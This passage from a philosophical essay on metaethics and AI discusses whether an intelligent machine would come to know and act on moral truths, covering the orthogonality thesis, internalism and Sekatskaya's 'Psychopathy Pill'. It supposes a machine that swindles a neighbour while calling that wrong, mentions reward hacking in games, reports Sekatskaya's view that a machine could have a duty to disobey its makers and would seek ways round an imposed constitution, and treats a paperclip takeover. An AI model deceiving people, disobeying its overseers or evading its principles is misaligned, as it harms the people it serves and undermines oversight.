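| An agent ought to do whatever it would want to do if it understood everything | Take the savings | Yes |

If an agent can fully understand something without being moved by it, the helium story could be true of us. If full understanding always moves people, the aliens could persuade us by explaining patiently, but it is hard to see how learning a fact could create a concern that had no existing basis in us. If we ought to do whatever we would want with full understanding, the helium story can't be true of us, but we have to say that the machine ought to rob the neighbour.

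Foot's example of the man who clasps his hands three times an hour suggests a partial answer. Making helium has no more to do with human good or harm than clasping one's hands, so it isn't a serious candidate for a moral duty. But in a less silly version of the story, some creatures' suffering matters as much as ours and we could never bring ourselves to pity them. I think a realist should accept that this could happen, because if the swindler can do wrong without ever being able to care about it, so can we. Anyone who discovered this about herself could still treat her indifference as a fault and try to cure it, or do her duty without seeing the point.

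### "Right" as a word for our own standard

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) avoids the helium problem by tying the word "right" to a standard that people already have. He compares a person's morality to a short computer program with a very long output. Bob can be mistaken about the output of his own morality because he has the facts wrong, has never heard a good argument, or doesn't notice that his upbringing is distorting his judgement. When Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't, each expects that the right facts and arguments would persuade most people. If they share a standard, at least one of them is mistaken about its output.

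A machine that maximises paperclips and one that maximises pencils share no such standard. Yudkowsky says they aren't disagreeing about anything, because no "should" remains once we take away every particular standard. Replying to a reader, he adds that someone with different values could correctly think those values "frooter" than ours, but that "frooter" doesn't mean "better".

On this view, the company's machine could understand our standard perfectly, and use it to predict when the neighbour will become suspicious, without acting on it. The swindle is still wrong, because "wrong" refers to our standard and the machine's values can't change what our word refers to. The neighbour can therefore say everything she wants to say. But the view resembles appraiser relativism, since the machine could say just as truly that swindling her was the frooter thing to do. A realist will ask why our standard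 deserves priority. Yudkowsky can only reply that "deserves" also gets its meaning from some particular standard.

Richard Chappell, who defended Parfit against Street, objects that people can disagree even if no argument could change one person's mind. Bob, for example, may be so stubborn that only brain surgery would change his. Chappell would still call Bob mistaken. He suspects that Yudkowsky can't, if Bob's morality depends on what Bob would come to believe in response to facts and arguments.

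Yudkowsky is reluctant to treat human beings as he treats the paperclip machine. He says that a psychopath still shares our standard if, knowing all the facts, he would take a pill that made him care about other people. Yudkowsky would take such a pill himself if he learned that brain damage had left him unable to care. He allows that some psychopaths might refuse it. We might have nothing to argue about with those psychopaths, but they could still have wronged somebody.

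### Would a cleverer machine see its mistake?

According to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom named in 2012, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom measures intelligence by how well the agent achieves its goals. If the thesis is right, we can't count on a machine to drop a vicious goal once it becomes intelligent enough. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine far more intelligent than any human turns the whole world, people included, into paperclips.

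Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine that outdoes us in every field must outdo us in ethics too. They imagine such a machine with the goal of winning at Go. It could work out that it might rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why it should stop thinking there, before realizing that killing people is bad or that winning at Go may not be worth it.

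Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could ask itself whether its goal is a good one, but it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. If a machine that makes paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and it will usually keep its goal. An exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it came across unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised a huge number of paperclips if it did. The first machine would then change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips, not because it had learned anything about morality.

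Telling the machine that killing is objectively bad doesn't help much. It could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would leave less pleasure in the world, and still kill them because neither has anything to do with its goal.

For intelligence to correct the machine, Häggström thinks that three things must all be true. There must be moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals. A sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them. And an agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". (His name for the claim that such an agent can learn moral truths is "cognitivism", which philosophers normally use for the view that moral judgements can be true or false.)

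Realism by itself is therefore not enough, and neither is judgement internalism, which requires only that a moral judgement come with some motivation. A machine with a slight motive to spare the neighbour and a much stronger one to take her money would satisfy judgement internalism and still take the money.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that about 65% of the metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accept or lean towards moral realism, and about 41% accept or lean towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, roughly 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

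Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't claim to have refuted it. He admits his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine could have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is what the Tall Order denies. He also points out that moral correction might not be good for us. If pleasure is the only thing that matters, a machine that learned this might replace us with something that produces more of it. Bostrom has discussed a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and almost all the rest of the universe would be used to produce pleasure.

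### Knowing without caring

The amoralist is the test case for whether moral knowledge makes an agent act. If the indifferent swindler really knows that the swindle is wrong but isn't moved at all, a machine could presumably have the same knowledge without being moved by it.

Internalists can say that someone who calls an act wrong but has no motivation to avoid it doesn't really judge it wrong, and only means that other people call it wrong. Suppose a machine writes excellent papers on ethics, tells us that killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung argues that this doesn't make the machine any safer, because internalism is a claim about when we should say that someone has made a moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens to a machine as it becomes more intelligent.

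If internalists are right that nobody knows an act is wrong unless they are moved to avoid it, then intelligence doesn't guarantee moral knowledge, because a machine might have every fact and argument and still lack the motive that such knowledge requires. If they are mistaken, a machine can know that an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, and the knowledge won't stop it. Escaping this dilemma requires showing that good reasoning itself produces the motive, as Korsgaard and Smith tried to do.

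The same problem arises when we try to interpret what a machine tells us. Suppose a customer asks the company's machine whether it is wrong to take a confused woman's savings. The machine says it is, and the next day it takes the neighbour's savings. It may only be repeating what people usually say. It may have some motive to spare her, but a stronger one to raise money. Or the part of it that answers questions may have little influence on the part that chooses whom to telephone. We would have to rule out all of these before calling it an amoralist, and we have seen how hard that is even with prisoners. But its behaviour would still show that we can't predict what it will do from what it says about right and wrong.

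### Could morality come with learning?

In 2020, Railton suggested that morality might be difficult to leave out of an intelligent machine. According to Dung, Railton thinks the abilities to respond to evidence and to what matters morally may depend on each other as they develop, in which case engineers might be unable to remove the second without damaging the first. Part of Railton's support for this is that psychopaths have cognitive problems.

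That evidence is mixed. Psychopaths who plan badly fit Railton's suggestion, but the man who spent six months winning his neighbour's trust seems to have responded to evidence very well. Dung's main reply is that an agent can be good at moral reasoning without caring about the result. A machine could give better answers than any philosopher about what it ought to do and still have no motive to do it.

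Dung also points to reinforcement learning, which engineers use to train many AI systems. They specify a reward, and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. They can train a system to do this very well for almost any reward, however pointless. In some video games, systems have learned to score by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game. This suggests that a skilled system can have almost any goal, though Dung leaves open whether the same holds for systems with abilities as broad as ours, or for systems that engineers train in other ways.

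People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, which might seem to count against the orthogonality thesis. Dung answers that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. That answer isn't very good, because people have starved themselves to death for a cause. Dung's better answer is that machines may differ from us in this respect, so the fact that we change our final goals doesn't show that a machine would.

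### Two pills

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful about what will happen if realism is true. She compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A human, a machine and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all get the same result. If moral truths are like this, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and machines will agree about them. The machine would then do right voluntarily. If its makers told it to do something it had discovered to be wrong, it would have a duty to disobey.

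The comparison with mathematics may be too optimistic. Careful reasoning can expose a mistake in a proof, but the values of Street's coherent eccentrics may contain no contradiction to expose. Sekatskaya also insists that free agents can break moral laws they recognise. This is hard to reconcile with her claim that a machine will depart from our values only where our values are mistaken. A machine that is free to do wrong might agree with our values completely and still act against them, for example by robbing the neighbour.

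Sekatskaya's second hope doesn't depend on realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because they live in similar surroundings, and agents who need to cooperate might develop similar rules for the same sort of reason. A machine might also pick up something like a human moral sense from its training and from what people have written. But a machine able to rewrite itself could delete this moral sense once it no longer needed us.

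Sekatskaya compares this with taking a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make us stop caring about babies and perhaps even enjoy killing them. We would refuse such a pill, even if somebody offered us a reward and we knew we would suffer no consequences. She thinks a machine could refuse it too, provided that it wholeheartedly identified with its values and we respected its freedom. She doubts we can bring this about by force. Her example is the AI company Anthropic, which trains models to criticise and revise their answers according to a written constitution. She thinks an advanced machine would treat such principles as external constraints and look for a way round them. This may happen, but it doesn't follow merely from somebody else having imposed the principles. Parents impose values on their children, and many children come to hold those values as their own.

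Sekatskaya says that writers on AI have overlooked the possibility that a machine would choose to keep its moral sense. But that choice follows from Häggström's account of why a machine would keep its goals. We refuse the Psychopathy Pill because we judge it by the values we have now, and the paperclip machine refuses to start protecting ecosystems for the same reason. Likewise, a machine that cared about the neighbour would refuse a pill that made it callous. A machine that wanted only her money would go on robbing her, and it would refuse Yudkowsky's pill, which would make it care about her, unless caring brought in more money. Both machines would be keeping the values their designers gave them.
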